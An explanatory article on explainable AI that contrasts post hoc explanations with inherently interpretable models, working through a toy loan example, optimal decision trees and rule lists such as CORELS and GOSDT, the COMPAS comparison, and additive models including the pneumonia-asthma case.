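# Explainable AI and transparent alternatives to deep neural networks

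## What makes a model opaque, and what an explanation has to do

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to give people reasons they can check for an AI system's outputs. Most of the work concerns machine learning, where a computer fits a model to past examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The model takes in facts about a new case and returns a prediction, such as the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. A model is opaque, or a black box, when nobody can follow how it gets from the facts to the prediction. Large neural networks are opaque even when every number in them is visible, whereas anyone can redo the sum behind a prediction from an old-fashioned scorecard.

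Researchers can either fit a transparent model or keep the opaque one and add a post hoc explanation. A transparent model, also called inherently interpretable, has a computation simple or structured enough to serve as its own explanation. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) compares definitions from thirteen sources, some of which treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, while others reserve "explainable" for post hoc methods. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, one of the thirteen, also counts a model as a black box when its owner keeps it secret. Secrecy is a separate problem, because publishing a secret scorecard would immediately make it understandable but publishing a large neural network would do little to explain it.

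### A loan model with four cases

Suppose a bank records whether each applicant has high debt and whether they have made late payments. Its model predicts the risk of default, and the bank refuses the loan if the predicted risk is 25% or more.

| High debt | Late payments | Predicted risk of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | Approve |
| Yes | No | 20% | Approve |
| No | Yes | 30% | Refuse |
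| Yes | Yes | 60% | Refuse |

The example is invented, but its inputs are realistic. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO uses debt ratio and the number of late payments among its inputs. In the example, high debt adds 10 points of risk for an applicant with a clean payment record and 30 points for one with late payments. This difference causes much of the difficulty in explaining even this tiny model.

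### How a neural network computes

A neural network produces such predictions through layers of simple sums. Write d = 1 for high debt and l = 1 for late payments, and 0 otherwise. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces any negative number with zero. The next layer does the same with the numbers it receives. Two units between input and output are enough for the loan table:

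- a = max(0, d + 2l)
- b = max(0, d + 2l − 2)
- risk in per cent = 10 + 10a + 20b

For an applicant with both problems, a is 3 and b is 1, so the risk is 10 + 30 + 20 = 60. For an applicant with high debt only, a is 1, the total in b is −1 and becomes 0, and the risk is 20.

In practice, these weights come from training rather than from an engineer's choices. Training starts from arbitrary values, compares the predictions with known outcomes, and repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The usual goal is only to make the error small, which doesn't require the units to represent quantities that a person could name. Even unit a, which is debt plus twice late payments, has no natural name.

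A different network gives the same four risks. Its three units compute max(0, d), max(0, l) and max(0, d + l − 1), and its output is 10 plus 10 times the first, 20 times the second and 20 times the third. These units do have names: "high debt", "late payments" and "both at once". Someone who has only the predictions cannot tell the two networks apart.

A model's weights are hard to interpret on their own because a weight has no fixed effect. In unit b, the weight on debt matters only for applicants with late payments, because without them the total stays below zero either way. With nine numbers, a reader can trace this on paper. A large language model has billions of weights, and the effect of each depends on the state of many other units for a given input. A network may also represent more features than it has units by overlapping them, a hypothesis that researchers call superposition. The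 weights therefore describe the computation exactly but are almost useless to someone who wants to know why one applicant came out at 60%.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton separated three properties that people have in mind when they call a model transparent.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan table and the two-unit network are both simulatable. Decision trees, which send each case down a branching series of questions, are less clear. A tree with thousands of branches is too big to hold in mind, yet any single case may pass through only a dozen questions. Lipton therefore allows two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and one based on the work needed for a single prediction.

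Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning one can put into words. The three-unit network meets this standard, but the two-unit network does so barely, if at all. The standard also rules out models that run on anonymised or heavily processed features. Even when a parameter's meaning seems obvious, it may depend on the model's other inputs. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

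Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of the inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Such a guarantee matters to anyone who plans to retrain a model automatically, but very little to a loan applicant.

Later work uses these terms differently. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), "algorithmic transparency" means that the mathematics from input to output is open, with no mention of training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, arranges the three properties as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is wrong under Lipton's definitions, because anyone can run the two-unit network by hand, even though one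 of its units has no name and the usual way of training it comes without a guarantee.

Lipton also concluded that no family of models is inherently transparent, a point that people who recommend "simple" models tend to skip. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Transparency depends on the model's size, its inputs and the reader.

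### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

A post hoc explanation may be a text, a picture, a set of similar past cases, or a simple model that imitates the opaque one. Such explanations are attractive, Lipton notes, because they require no loss of predictive accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes global explanations, which cover the whole model, from local ones, which cover one decision. The full loan table is global. "The risk was 60% because the file showed both high debt and late payments" is local, and a reader cannot work out from it what would happen to the next applicant.

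Now suppose the bank publishes an explanation saying that its model starts everyone at 10%, then adds 10 points for high debt and 20 for late payments. The explanation is easy to understand and fits what people believe about credit. It gives risks of 10, 20, 30 and 40%, so it matches the bank's decision in all four cases. But it is false, because the model gives an applicant with both problems a risk of 60%. Probably nobody would notice until the bank raised its threshold to 50%. The bank would then still refuse that applicant, even though the published explanation implies that the applicant should get the loan.

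In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. They worry most about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

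People cannot check whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These highlights would help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

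Jacovi and Goldberg are just as suspicious of transparent models, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that has to be verified. Their example is attention weights, the numbers inside many language models that set how strongly each word draws on the others. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that. The warning applies little to the four-row loan table, which is the whole computation, and more to networks with one readable part, where the prediction may depend on the rest.

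Post hoc methods probably can't be perfectly faithful. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so the two will differ on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to grade faithfulness by task or by region of the input, and to stop treating a single counterexample as a refutation. That seems right, but anyone who offers an explanation must then also measure how far it departs from the model and in which cases.

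### Who is asking

The field's name comes from work on a system built for players of a US Army training game. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes how players could click on a computer-controlled soldier after a mission and ask about its platoon's behaviour. The system followed the example of medical programs such as Mycin, whose developers had learned that doctors would not accept a diagnosis without an explanation. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits the 2004 paper with the first use of the abbreviation XAI. The term spread through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which drew up a programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). According to *DARPA's Explainable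 Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), the agency chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because it wanted to draw on the psychology of explanation. Eleven teams worked on deep networks modified to yield explanations, on models with readable structure, and on simple models inferred from an opaque model's behaviour, while another team studied what makes an explanation work for people. One of the eleven teams concluded in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) that explanations need close tailoring to their scenario, and found that people form wildly wrong pictures of AI systems and are slow to drop them.

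So the work starts with a question and a person who asks it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) distinguishes the people who create a system, operate it, act on its output, live with its decisions or examine it. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) makes do with developers, validators, operators and subjects. Four situations cover most of what follows from either list:

- A developer looking for faults needs a global explanation, because the fault may sit in cases that nobody has complained about. If the loan table showed a 5% risk for late payments alone, a developer would suspect the data. Perhaps the bank had lent to such people only when they had a guarantor.
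- A professional deciding whether to rely on a prediction has one case on the desk, and a local explanation fits it. A loan officer who sees that late payments produced the 30%, and who knows that they stem from the bank's own clerical error, has grounds to overrule the model. The officer also needs to know where the model tends to fail. Lipton observes that supervision may always be worth keeping if the model goes wrong on cases that people get right.
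- Someone refused a loan wants to know what would have led to a different answer. That is a counterfactual explanation, and the law may oblige the lender to give reasons of some kind. For the applicant at 60%, lower debt alone would leave the risk at 30% and the loan refused, while a clean payment record would bring it to 20% and an approval. A letter that mentioned only the debt would send this person off to fix the wrong thing.
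- An auditor has to reconstruct past decisions and compare the model with a rule or a standard. This takes a faithful account of the whole model and a log of the inputs behind each decision. A transparent model supplies the account directly; with a post hoc explanation the auditor must first ask how faithful it is.

One explanation seldom serves two of these people. Garouani and colleagues note that counterfactual explanations give end users something to act on but fall short of what developers need. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) shows a similar conflict in a payment-fraud system. The system combines 250 decision trees over 87 inputs and scores about 4.2 million payments a day, with 200 milliseconds to score and explain each one. Roughly 0.08% of the payments are fraudulent. The model catches 83% of those, and 71% of its alarms are correct. If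 those rates hold in live use, it raises a false alarm on about 1,100 honest payments every day. An analyst who reviews one of them wants the few inputs that set off the alarm, fast enough to release the payment. A compliance officer wants tamper-evident records that can be used to reconstruct any decision to block a payment, and a short list of inputs provides only a small part of that. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, makes the general point that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post hoc explanation automatically meets the recipient's need.

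### The order of work

Once the question and the audience are clear, someone who must deliver or judge an explainable system can start with models that people can read. These are small decision trees, rule lists and point scores, then additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, and then formulas or short programs that replace a network. The next step is to measure how much accuracy each loses compared with the best opaque model on the same data. Gunning and Aha drew this loss as a general tendency in a graph they called notional, while Rudin argues that for many tasks there is no loss, so measuring it on the task itself is more useful than relying on either view. Image tasks need networks with named concepts or prototype examples built in.

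If an opaque model is kept, explaining it involves attributing its predictions to their inputs, testing whether those attributions accurately reflect the model, and finding reasons that help the person affected. Language models need their own methods, which either interpret the internals of a trained model or train it to be interpretable from the start. A user trial then tests whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. There is enough evidence to choose an approach for the task only after that trial.

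## Fitting small decision trees, rule lists and point scores

Decision trees, rule lists and point scores are usually the first models to try on a table of meaningful features, because a person can work out their predictions on paper in a few steps. A decision tree starts with one question about the case, and each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules. The first rule that fits the case gives the prediction, and a default at the end covers cases that fit none of the rules. A point score, also called a scoring system, adds a small whole number for each fact that applies and compares the total with a threshold.

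The loan example can take any of these forms. A tree that splits on late payments and then on high debt has four leaves, which hold the four risks. If the bank only needs decisions, a single rule is enough: refuse if there are late payments. This reproduces all four decisions, and refused applicants still get the right advice. But the bank loses the four separate risk estimates. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common and each leaf holds the average risk of its members, everyone with a clean record gets 15% and everyone with late payments gets 45%. If the bank later raised its threshold to 50%, these averages would lead it to approve every applicant, including those whose actual risk is 60%.

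As a point score, the model gives 1 point for high debt and 2 for late payments, and the bank refuses at 2 or more. Adding a table that converts totals into probabilities makes this a risk score. Here totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 convert to 10, 20, 30 and 60%. Each combination of the two features keeps its own probability, but only because the four totals differ. With more features, quite different applicants share a total, and high debt adds the same point whatever their other features. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends trees and rule lists for data with complicated interactions, and point scores for medicine and criminal justice, where people may need to memorise the model.

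One of their examples is a screening score for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep:

| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | a further 2 |
| Female | −6 |

A patient who scores above 1 should go to a clinic for a test. A 65-year-old woman with hypertension scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she should go. Without hypertension, she would score −2 and stay at home.

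### Growing a tree greedily or searching for the best one

Programs such as CART and C4.5 fit trees greedily. They try every possible first question, keep the one that best separates the outcomes, repeat this inside each branch, and then prune branches that add little. They never go back to replace a bad early question. Suppose the four kinds of applicant are again equally common, and people default only if they have exactly one of the two problems. Neither question helps on its own, because each leaves both groups as mixed as before. A greedy program therefore has no basis for choosing either one, although the two together sort everyone correctly.

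Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) add in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that nobody can tell how far a greedy tree falls short of the best possible tree. A poor result might mean that no small tree fits the data, or that the program missed a good one. Their algorithm, GOSDT, searches until it has proved that no tree does better than the one it has found. An older algorithm, CORELS, does the same for rule lists.

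Rudin and colleagues report that on Monk 2, a classic test data set, CART grew a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4% of new cases correctly, while GOSDT found a tree with 9 leaves that classified 73.2% correctly. Gains this large are not typical. On the criminal-justice data described below, CORELS and the greedy methods were equally accurate. CORELS produced a short rule list there, along with a proof that no list of the same kind does better.

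### The price of a leaf

"Better" needs a definition, since a tree with enough leaves can fit almost any training data. GOSDT minimises

score = error rate + λ × number of leaves

where λ (lambda) is a penalty that the user chooses. Take 100 training cases and two candidate trees:

| Tree | Errors | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 leaves | 12 | 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14 | 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.13 |
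| 6 leaves | 9 | 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15 | 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12 |

The small tree is better at the higher penalty and the large one at the lower. The large tree's four extra leaves save three errors, so it is worth using whenever λ is below 0.0075. A penalty of 0.01 means that each extra leaf must save at least one error per hundred cases. Analysts can set λ by testing on held-out data or by asking how large a model its users will accept. The proof of optimality holds only for the chosen λ, the training cases and the questions the analyst allowed in the model.

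CORELS uses the same formula but counts rules instead of leaves, and doesn't count the default.

### How bounds discard whole families

Checking every possible model one by one takes too long. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) worked with 122 candidate rules, which can form about 25 billion lists of up to five rules. They estimated that checking all lists of up to ten rules would take 21 million years.

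Both algorithms avoid this by branch and bound. They build models piece by piece and calculate the best score that any completion of a partial model could reach. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree so far has 2 leaves and a score of 0.14. The search now considers trees that share three finished leaves, which together misclassify 11 of the 100 cases. The remaining cases need at least one more leaf, so even if the rest of the tree makes no errors, the score will be at least 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.15. Every tree containing those three leaves is therefore worse than the 2-leaf tree, and the program can discard them all without building them.

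Other bounds follow from the same formula. No tree with 14 or more leaves can beat 0.14, since its penalty alone is at least that large. A rule that applies to very few people can't prevent enough errors to offset its penalty. With 6,217 training cases and λ at 0.005, CORELS can discard any rule list containing a rule that classifies fewer than 32 people correctly. If ten people have identical records and four defaulted, every model gets at least four of the ten wrong, so the program can add those errors to the bound in advance.

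In one of Angelino and colleagues' experiments, CORELS took about a minute on average to finish with all its bounds. Without that last bound, it had still not finished when it ran out of memory after two hours. In both of their main experiments, CORELS found the best list almost at once and spent nearly all its time proving that no better one existed.

GOSDT also reduces computation by working out the best way to split each group of cases only once. Different sequences of questions may lead to the same group, and the best split does not depend on which sequence led there, so the program reuses the answer.

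### Whole-number points

Many point scores in medicine came from expert judgement, or from fitting an ordinary linear model and rounding its weights. Rounding can badly distort the score. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a model with weights of 5.3 and 6.1 and many small ones, such as 0.31 and 0.25. The two large weights become 5 and 6, and the rest become 0. A patient with twenty risk factors worth 0.25 each therefore loses 5 points, about as much as the first feature contributes.

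SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model) and RiskSLIM, both from Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, choose the whole numbers directly. The user restricts each feature's points to a range such as −10 to 10, and the objective is again a loss plus a penalty, this time on the number of features with non-zero points. SLIM counts classification errors, so a general-purpose solver for whole-number problems can do the search. RiskSLIM is for risk scores, so it uses the logistic loss, which is larger when a wrong prediction is more confident. Such solvers can't handle this curved function directly, so RiskSLIM approximates it from below with flat pieces and adds more where the fit is too loose. Intensive care units use 2HELPS2B, a score built with RiskSLIM, in treatment decisions.

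Cruder fitting methods can produce worse rules, as an example from policing suggests. Goel and colleagues wanted a rule to help New York police decide whom to search among people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. They cut a regression from 7,705 variables to three and rounded the weights, which gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a suspicious bulge and 1 for sights and sounds of criminal activity. When Angelino and colleagues rebuilt this score, they found that searching people with 2 or more points would have found under 25% of the weapons, while searching everyone with at least 1 point would have meant searching over 30% of the people stopped.
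Using Angelino and colleagues' own rule lists, police would have found at least 40% of the weapons while searching well under 25% of the people stopped. Rounding is only part of the reason for the difference, because the score also used only three of the original variables.

### A three-rule list against the COMPAS score

The best-known argument for these models comes from criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire of more than 130 items. Courts across the United States use it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, although its formula is secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that the scores were racially biased, and published records of people in Broward County, Florida, who were scored before trial in 2013 and 2014.

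Angelino and colleagues used 6,907 of these records to predict who would face a new charge within two years, as 46% of the people did. With λ at 0.005, a typical result from CORELS was:

- If the person is aged 18–20 and male, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–22 and has 2 or 3 prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 prior offences, predict a new charge.
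- Otherwise, predict none.

Angelino and colleagues split the data into ten parts and tested a list on each part after fitting it to the other nine. The lists were right for 66.5% of people on average. COMPAS was right for 66.0%, counting medium and high scores (5 to 10) as predictions of a new charge. Accuracy varied by nearly 2 points from one part to the next, so the half-point difference is too small to show that the lists are more accurate. Logistic regression, random forests and other standard methods did no better. Both COMPAS and the rule lists falsely flagged black defendants more often than white ones. The rule lists did so without using race, and Angelino and colleagues point out that black defendants in these records were younger on average and had longer criminal histories.

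Critics have found many problems with the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing mistake by ProPublica had made the two-year reoffending rates artificially high. This affects how to read the accuracy figures, because predicting "no new charge" for everybody would be right for 54% of the people in these records, and for more than that if the true rate is lower. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) relays objections by Bao and colleagues that apply to any use of the records as a benchmark. Above all, a new charge is not the same as a new crime, and the records contain no reliable measure of new crimes.

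*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes a complaint from the maker of COMPAS that several of the tool's risk factors are missing from ProPublica's data. Their absence makes it harder to work out from the data how COMPAS operates, but it hardly weakens the accuracy comparison, because the COMPAS scores were based on those factors too and were still no more accurate.

The comparison is open to two more objections. First, CORELS fitted its lists to people from the same county, using the same outcome as the test, while the COMPAS scores were ready-made. Second, reducing ten grades to two discards most of what COMPAS offers a judge who wants to tell a 5 from a 10. A fairer test would also compare AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with a new charge above a randomly chosen person without one.

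Even so, given this result, a company that sells courts a secret score should have to show that it predicts better than a simple list. The score uses 130 inputs, each of which someone can mistype, and on these records it did not beat a list based on age, sex and prior offences. Neither is a good predictor, since both get about one person in three wrong.

### Signs that a small model has failed

A model may change when the data change slightly. In seven of the ten rounds on the Broward data, CORELS returned the list above or an equivalent one. In the other three, it added a rule that flags people aged 23–25 with 2 or 3 prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would get a different prediction depending on which tenth of the records the researchers had held out. When CORELS could use only age and prior offences, it returned the same list every time, with similar accuracy. Lower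 penalties made the lists longer and less stable. Trees can vary even more, because a different first question changes everything below it. A good check is to refit the model on resampled data and count how many people's predictions change, since two lists can look different and still make the same predictions for everyone. Instability also suggests that many different models are about equally good, which is the subject of research on the Rashomon set.

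A model can also have too many rules. On a smaller set of New York police stops, the best list had two rules at λ = 0.04 and between six and ten at λ = 0.0025. The tenth rule in a list applies only to people who match none of the first nine, so a reader has to keep nine exceptions in mind to understand it. One warning sign is a tree that keeps growing while its accuracy on new cases does not improve. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes this in the larger trees that a commercial product fitted to COMPAS and FICO credit data.

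Search time is a harder limit. On the same police stops, CORELS took 0.6 seconds at the highest penalty and about 27 minutes at the lowest. The number of features matters more than the number of cases. Lin and colleagues say GOSDT easily handles tens of thousands of cases but works best with a small or medium number of features. Numerical features slow the search because the program has to turn them into yes-or-no questions. An income column with 5,000 distinct values adds 4,999 possible cut-offs to the search. Some programs skip cut-offs that look useless, but Lin and colleagues constructed a data set on which a common version of this shortcut lowers the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. When time runs out, GOSDT reports the gap between its best tree's score and the lowest score it has not ruled out. If the gap is small, the tree is good enough to use, but if it is wide, the user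 has little more assurance than a greedy method gives.

These models are of little use on raw images or text because they depend on each feature meaning something on its own, as age or debt does. A tree for photographs would test whether a single pixel is brighter than some value, and nobody could learn anything from the result, even if the tree had only three leaves.

### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

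Recent solvers mostly aim to run faster and handle more features. One lasting approach uses an opaque model to guide the search. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* first fits a boosted ensemble, which adds up many tiny trees, and uses it to guess which parts of the search GOSDT can skip. On the COMPAS and FICO data, this version matched the commercial product on new cases and was generally faster. However, its proof of optimality depends on how accurate the guesses are. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares sixteen interpretable methods, including this version of GOSDT, and still finds that methods which explicitly optimise for sparse models take significantly longer to train.

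Among newer work, *RS-ORT* (2025) extends branch and bound to regression trees, which predict a quantity such as a price instead of a class. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) handles numerical features with a search that the user can stop at any point and still get a tree. *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) rewrites the tree problem in a new mathematical form, and *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) starts from a few candidate pieces of a tree and adds others as needed. Finding the best tree is NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast on every large problem, so better solvers can raise the limit on features but probably won't remove it.

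For point scores, the closest recent development is *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026). It searches for the best linear model with a fixed number of features, using graphics processors to examine many branches at once. The model's weights need not be whole numbers, so a hospital that wanted a bedside score would still have to round them or use a method like RiskSLIM.

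## Fitting additive models that show each feature's effect as a curve

A point score gives every patient aged 60 or over the same points, whether the patient is 61 or 90. An additive model also sums contributions from separate features, but each contribution can rise and fall along a curve. Its full name is generalized additive model, or GAM, and its formula is

g(prediction) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

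Here x₁ to x_K are the features, each f is a function of one feature, and β₀ is a constant called the intercept. The link function g sets the scale on which the effects add up. For a quantity such as a price, g usually leaves the prediction unchanged. For a probability p, the usual choice is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 100%. Adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If every f is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear or logistic regression.

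By convention, each function averages zero over the training data, so a positive value means more than the usual risk and a negative value means less. Plots of all K curves show the complete model, because the program predicts by reading a value off each curve and adding them. If two features interact, the model can include a function of both, shown as a heat map.

### The loan table as a sum

The loan example shows what a sum of single-feature effects can miss. Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common. Applicants with high debt have an average risk of 40% and the others 20%, so debt is worth 20 points. The same calculation gives 30 points for late payments. The additive model with the smallest squared error is

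risk in per cent = 5 + 20 × debt + 30 × late payments

| High debt | Late payments | Bank's model | Best additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | 5% | −5 |
| Yes | No | 20% | 25% | +5 |
| No | Yes | 30% | 35% | +5 |
| Yes | Yes | 60% | 55% | −5 |

Every cell is wrong by 5 points. The error matters most to the applicant with high debt only, whose estimated risk is exactly at the 25% threshold, so they are refused instead of getting a loan. Adding a pair term removes the error, because the model can then use the same sum as the earlier three-unit network: 10, plus 10 for debt, 20 for late payments and another 20 for both.

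Whether a model needs a pair term depends partly on the link function. On the log-odds scale, the standard fit without a pair term gives risks of about 8, 22, 32 and 58%. The error in each cell is less than 2 percentage points, and all four decisions are correct.

Pair terms also make the single-feature effects harder to read. The same model could instead start from the average risk of 30%, add 10 points for high debt or subtract 10 without it, and add 15 for late payments or subtract 15 without them. It would then add 5 for applicants with both problems or neither and subtract 5 for the rest. The predictions are identical, but high debt now seems to add 20 points instead of 10. The 10 is the effect for applicants with no late payments, while the 20 is the average over all applicants. Readers can't tell from the debt curve alone which effect it shows.

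### Boosting one feature at a time

Statisticians traditionally fitted the curves with splines, which are smooth by construction. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses decision trees instead, and can therefore follow sudden jumps. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first implementation in a Microsoft software package. For a numerical outcome, it works roughly as follows:

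1. Predict the average outcome for every case, and calculate each case's residual, which is the actual outcome minus the prediction.
2. Fit a very small tree to the residuals, using only the first feature. With two leaves, it asks a single question, such as whether income is above 40,000.
3. Add a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's function. This fraction is the learning rate.
4. Update the residuals, move on to the next feature, and keep going round all the features until predictions on held-out cases stop improving.
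5. Add up the trees for each feature. Thousands of one-question trees about income make a staircase-shaped curve.
6. Rank the pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they could explain, and fit the best few in the same way.

When the model predicts a probability, the trees correct the log odds instead. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) explains that in the pair stage, a filter called FAST ranks all the pairs, and the chosen ones are fitted only to what the single-feature curves left unexplained. On the loan data, an EBM would therefore find the version with the 20-point debt effect.

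InterpretML's current default learning rate for regression is 0.04, with up to 25,000 rounds. In the loan table, applicants with high debt are 10 points above the average, and the first tree for debt raises their part of the curve by only 4% of that, or 0.4. The curve reaches 8.7 after 50 rounds and 9.8 after 100. The program also repeats the fit on 16 resamples of the data, averages the resulting curves, and uses the spread between them to calculate error bars.

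Such small steps matter when features overlap. Suppose two columns are identical. At a learning rate of 1, whichever column comes first gets the whole effect. At 0.04, they split it about 51% to 49%, so the order hardly matters.

Ordinary boosting programs such as XGBoost let one tree split on several features, which mixes their effects, so there are no separate curves to plot. The EBM's restriction makes training slower, but prediction is very fast because it requires only lookups and additions. In Nori and colleagues' tests on five data sets, with every program on its default settings, the EBM's AUC ranged from 0.006 below XGBoost's to 0.046 above it. The largest gain came on a data set of just 303 heart patients. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared models on twenty data sets and found no strict trade-off between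 performance and interpretability.

### One small network per feature

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) replaced the trees with neural networks. Each feature has its own network, which takes only that feature as input, and the model adds up the networks' outputs. Training adjusts all the networks together. A plot of each network's output against its input shows everything the network can do, so nobody has to follow the weights inside it.

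Agarwal and colleagues found that standard networks produce curves that are too smooth. When they made a test data set with random jumps, a network with 1,024 ordinary units failed to follow them. They therefore designed a unit that computes f(e^w × (x − b)), where w and b are learned and f is a standard activation function. Because w is an exponent, a value of 4 gives a slope of about 55, and a small change in w can make a curve much steeper. These units also fit noise easily, so they need strong regularization, such as randomly switching some of them off during training.

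Neural additive models and EBMs were about equally accurate, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the neural version for ordinary tabular data. On California house prices, the neural version's typical error was 23% smaller than linear regression's but 14% larger than an unrestricted neural network's. On FICO credit scores, its error was 5% larger than the unrestricted network's.

The main reason to use neural networks for the curves is that they can be built into larger networks. Agarwal and colleagues used a neural additive model to set the parameters of another model, which estimated how much different treatments helped more than 3,000 Covid-19 patients. Neural networks can also share curves between related prediction tasks, which the standard boosted-tree packages don't support.

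### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known use of additive models began with a neural network that was never deployed. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules from similar data produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

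Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If a hospital had used the prediction of low risk to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that made the risk low.

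The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried that they couldn't find out what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, leading the networks to predict a low risk for them. The project used logistic regression instead, where anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

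Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the project's data sets. It covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, and had 46 features. The model had a curve for each feature and terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its "curve" is two values, and the value for patients with asthma was below zero. This was the same pattern as before, but now it was visible in the model.

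Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to edit the model without retraining it. Deleting the asthma term makes the model treat patients with asthma like otherwise similar patients. Redrawing the term by hand can make asthma raise the predicted risk. Deleting a term does not change the average risk score, because each term averages zero.

The additive models had the best AUC on the pneumonia data. The second column comes from a larger task, in which the models predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge:

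| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive, with pair terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

This comparison does not include a neural network. The original networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same pneumonia data, which would put them at around 0.86, level with the additive model. The well-known gap between 0.86 and 0.77 comes from a different data set.

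The curves also showed that the decision not to trust the networks was right. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, probably for similar reasons. The 1990s team had missed both of these effects. Caruana's own account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease.

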